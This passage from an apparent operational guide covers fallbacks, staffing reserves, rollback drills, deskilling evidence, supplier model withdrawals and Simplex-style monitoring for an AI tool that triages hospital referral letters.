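Staff should practise stopping the tool and undoing its work before they need to. AWS recommends rollback drills, because a procedure that nobody has tried may not work. In a drill at the desk, the tool might process 20 fictional referrals, and staff would then stop it, find all 20 and restore them without help from the model or the supplier. If they find only 17, the log is incomplete.

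Drills also carry risks. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The hospital should give its fictional patients names that are easy to search for, and remove them all before its own desk reopens.

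## Keeping the work going without the model

Another 200 letters arrive every day while staff look for the ones a faulty tool got wrong. M-25-21 directs US agencies to give high-impact AI an appropriate fail-safe where practicable, but if the hospital could only switch the tool off, unread letters would pile up at the referral desk. The hospital also needs another way to process letters, and should choose it while staff can still work without the tool.

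### Kinds of fallback

| Fallback | At the referral desk | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working by hand | Readers sort every letter, as they did before | People can deal with unusual letters and unreadable faxes | Takes 83 hours a week, from readers who may be out of practice |
| Fixed rules | A program puts letters containing "suspected cancer" on top of the pile | Cheap, predictable and easy to run on the hospital's own computers | Misses urgent letters that use other words |
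| Older statistical model | A small model scores letters on the hospital's own server | No supplier can withdraw it | Gets out of date unless somebody maintains it |
| Second supplier's model | The desk sends its letters to another company | May preserve most of the time saved | Needs its own tests, and may fail for the same reason as the first |
| Reduced service | The desk reads letters to the riskiest clinics first and tells family doctors that the rest will wait | Directs scarce hours to the patients most likely to need them | Some of the patients who wait will be urgent |

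A second supplier's model can serve as a fallback only if the hospital has already set a threshold for it and tested it by replay and shadow run, as it would any new model. Otherwise the hospital would be starting an unplanned pilot during an emergency. The hospital can keep the second model ready by running it silently on a sample of letters each week.

### How many staff to keep

The tool is expected to save a net 1.2 minutes a letter, reducing the staff time the desk needs from 83 hours a week to about 63. If the hospital cuts staffing to match, a week without the tool leaves 20 hours of work undone, or 240 letters, about five of them urgent.

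The true number of letters left over could be higher, because about 17 of the 63 hours go to oversight. If the people who do that work are not trained readers, the desk has only 47 hours of reading time, which is enough for 560 letters and leaves 440 unread.

The backlog will still be there when the tool comes back. At 3.8 minutes each with the tool, 240 letters take 15 extra hours. A desk with exactly 63 hours a week has no spare time for them and never catches up. With six spare hours a week, it needs two and a half weeks.

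Keeping 20 hours a week idle would cancel the whole saving. But six readers could cover a week without the tool by each working a little over three hours of overtime. In 2026, customers of an AI company had an interruption of 19 days. Covering one that long would take about nine hours of overtime each, and the hospital might need to borrow trained readers from other departments. It could also fill the hours the tool saves by giving the desk's staff work that can wait, such as tidying old records. They could drop this work during an outage, so the reserve would cost much less.

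If the readers still cannot finish, a fixed rule can help them decide what to read first. Suppose a keyword search picks out 100 of the week's letters, 12 of them urgent. If the readers take those first and then get through 660 of the other 900, about two urgent letters are left unread on average, instead of about five without the rule. The rule is useful for ordering the letters but would be a poor replacement for the readers, because it misses eight of the 20 urgent ones.

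### Whether staff lose the skill

Extra hours will not help much if readers have become worse at sorting without the tool. The best-known evidence for such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

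The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked in both periods. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

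Chance is an unlikely explanation, but something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have made doctors tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues point out that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Their analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways.

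The results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had managed earlier without it. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without the AI, whereas lost skill should matter less when the AI is helping. However, this smaller gap could be due to chance.

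A Norwegian trial found no clear drop in polyp detection after doctors lost access to AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they had AI and 30.0% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

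The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the first days of an outage would be the most dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

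Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the Polish study's title, recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses. Regular practice seems worthwhile even if the hypothesis turns out to be wrong, because it takes little time. If the referral desk works by hand for one day a fortnight, it loses about four of the 40 hours that the tool saves in that time, and it can regularly measure how well its readers do alone.

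### Backups that fail together

Two models are much safer than one only if they fail at different times. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a cloud service they both use, both are down for more than nine hours a year.

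The shared cause may be hard to see from the outside. Two suppliers can use the same cloud company or build on the same underlying model, and both may receive their letters through the same hospital software. If that software drops the second page of every fax, both models will score incomplete letters, and their agreement will make a wrong score look right. A person who opens the original fax would see the missing page.

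The hospital can ask each supplier which model, cloud company and region it uses, and list the hospital systems that each tool depends on. It should then cut off any dependencies the tools share, one at a time, in a test copy of its system. Staff working by hand are the most independent fallback, but they may also depend on the network. If the letters arrive only on a screen, the desk also needs a way to print them.

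### When a supplier withdraws the model

A model can also become unavailable because of a government order or a business decision. Customers got very different amounts of warning in three kinds of case from 2026.

| Models | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | OpenAI extended access on the last day and later agreed to continue |
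| GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | OpenAI set a permanent shutdown for 11 December |

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

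Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a customer who had already tested one of them could have switched to it without changing supplier. A customer whose main and backup tools both ran on Fable 5 would have lost both. McCann (2026) warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the models returned with new safeguards and changes to access. A hospital that uses Fable 5 should therefore rerun its tests before relying on the restored model. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

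Cursor, a programming tool that offers its customers models from several companies, kept its access to OpenAI's models despite a planned cut-off. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced on 28 August that OpenAI intended to withdraw its models on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI extended access that day without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that a new agreement on 2 December kept the models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build.

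Cursor was fairly well prepared to lose OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models on Cursor. A referral desk that sends every letter to one model would be much less prepared for the same notice.

Retirements are more predictable, and usually final. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave notice on 11 June and that requests to these models would return an error after the shutdown. Versions customers had adapted with their own data would stop working the same day. OpenAI had already shut down o3-mini and o4-mini on 23 October.

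Google planned instead to send requests for its Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash models automatically to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps a customer's software running, but it is riskier for a pilot because the new model would sort letters with a threshold the hospital chose for the old one, and the desk would get no error message to alert it to the change. If the supplier's replies include the model's name, the hospital can use a simple program to stop the tool when the name changes.

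Six months is enough time to replay old letters through a replacement model and run it in shadow for several weeks. Seventy-six days is tight, and a sudden government order leaves no time. The hospital can negotiate a notice period with its supplier, but no contract will protect it from a government order. If the hospital runs a model on its own server, it avoids the supplier's retirement dates, but somebody has to maintain the model.

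### Switching before it is too late: the Simplex design

A fallback also has to start early enough. One solution from engineers who design control systems for machines is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

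The design has three parts. A *complex controller*, which may be an AI system, normally runs the machine because it performs better. A *simple controller* is less capable, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A *monitor*, also verified, decides which of them is in charge. It works in a loop:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where that action could take the machine before the next check.
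3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the monitor allows the action.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The monitor therefore has to act before anything goes wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets all the safety limits, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from that state onward. Some admissible states are not recoverable. For example, a car moving towards a wall at 20 metres per second might need 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

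The monitor also needs a margin based on how much the state can change between checks. If it checks the car every half-second, the car can travel another ten metres before the next check, so the monitor must brake at 50 metres. The margin must be slightly larger if the car might be accelerating.

In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, the simple controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Switching back to the complex controller also needs care, because repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a minimum time, the *dwell time*, for the machine to settle before the complex controller may take over again.

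The guarantee holds only if the simple controller is safe, engineers know which states it can recover from, and both it and the monitor keep running. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of these recoverable states as the main constraint on safe switching. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the simple controller leaves the machine unprotected.

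At the referral desk, sorting by hand is the simple controller, and the staffing cut may have made it unsafe. With 63 hours a week, readers can sort 152 letters a day, but 200 arrive, so the pile grows from the first hour, however early the monitor switches to hand sorting.

Suppose instead that the hospital can call in enough people to sort 250 letters a day. The pile then shrinks by 50 letters a day, so if the hospital accepts up to three days of catching up, the pile must never exceed 150. About 25 letters arrive each working hour, so a program that checks every two hours should call people in when 100 letters are waiting, because there could be 150 by the next check. This assumes that they can start at once. If they need an hour to get to the desk, the program should call them in at 75 letters.

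This kind of monitor protects the desk well against a tool that stops or slows down, but the desk still needs its random checks to detect a tool that is sorting badly.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres are an older example of AI control with a conventional fallback. In 2016, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. The operators learned better ways to run the plant but found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, Google had let the system control the cooling directly at several sites.

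DeepMind described the arrangement in 2018. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose actions that would save energy within the safety limits. The site's own control system checked each instruction before carrying it out. If the AI broke a safety limit, control returned automatically and smoothly to the site's ordinary rules. Operators could also switch the AI off at any time.

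This is the company's own account, but the design seems sensible, and Google had unusually good conditions for falling back to the ordinary controls. Those controls had run the plant before the AI arrived, and they were automatic, so falling back required no extra staff and nobody could forget how to do the work. Sensors could also show whether the plant was too hot. The referral desk has to create most of these conditions itself, by keeping enough readers, giving them practice and checking samples of their work.

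### Practising without the model

A drill shows whether the fallback works as planned. The first drill should be announced in advance so that staff can fix the obvious problems. Later drills should come without warning to staff, because people who know the date will clear the backlog the day before. The clinical lead should know about each drill beforehand, cancel it if the desk is short of staff, and end it if patients may come to harm.

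Suppose a manager switches off the tool at ten on a Tuesday morning and leaves it off until the end of Wednesday. The readers notice after 40 minutes, spend another 35 finding the instructions and reopening the old queue, and sort their first letter by hand at 11:15. By then, 31 letters are waiting. The readers sort 19 an hour while 25 arrive, so by five on Wednesday the backlog is 114. The slow start accounts for 31 of these letters and the shortage of staff for the other 83. Better instructions would help, but the hospital would gain more by arranging extra readers.

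The evaluators should record when staff noticed the switch-off, when they started sorting by hand, how large the backlog grew, how long they took to clear it, and what mistakes they made. Two days bring only about eight urgent letters, too few to measure mistakes well. The evaluators can add 20 old letters that specialists have already judged urgent, relabelled as belonging to fictional patients. If readers catch 14 of them, the 95% interval for the share caught is 48% to 85%. This interval is wide, but all of it is below the 88% that readers caught unaided in the shadow run, so the hospital would have good reason to schedule more practice.

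The drill also covers restarting the tool. Staff have to enter the decisions they made without it, and the tool must not score those letters again or book second appointments for the same patients. As with a dwell time, the desk could wait to use the flags again until the pile is clear and the tool has scored a test batch correctly.

*Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), by Larsen, Fong and colleagues, examined 76 reports of safety problems linked to outages of hospitals' electronic records. In nearly half of them, staff had no downtime procedure or had not followed it. About half of the reports involved laboratory orders and results, and mix-ups over patients' identity were common. These proportions are rough, because staff report only some of the problems they see. A drill at the referral desk should therefore also check that each handwritten decision gets back into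 the right patient's file, and whoever is on duty should have to run the drill from the printed instructions.
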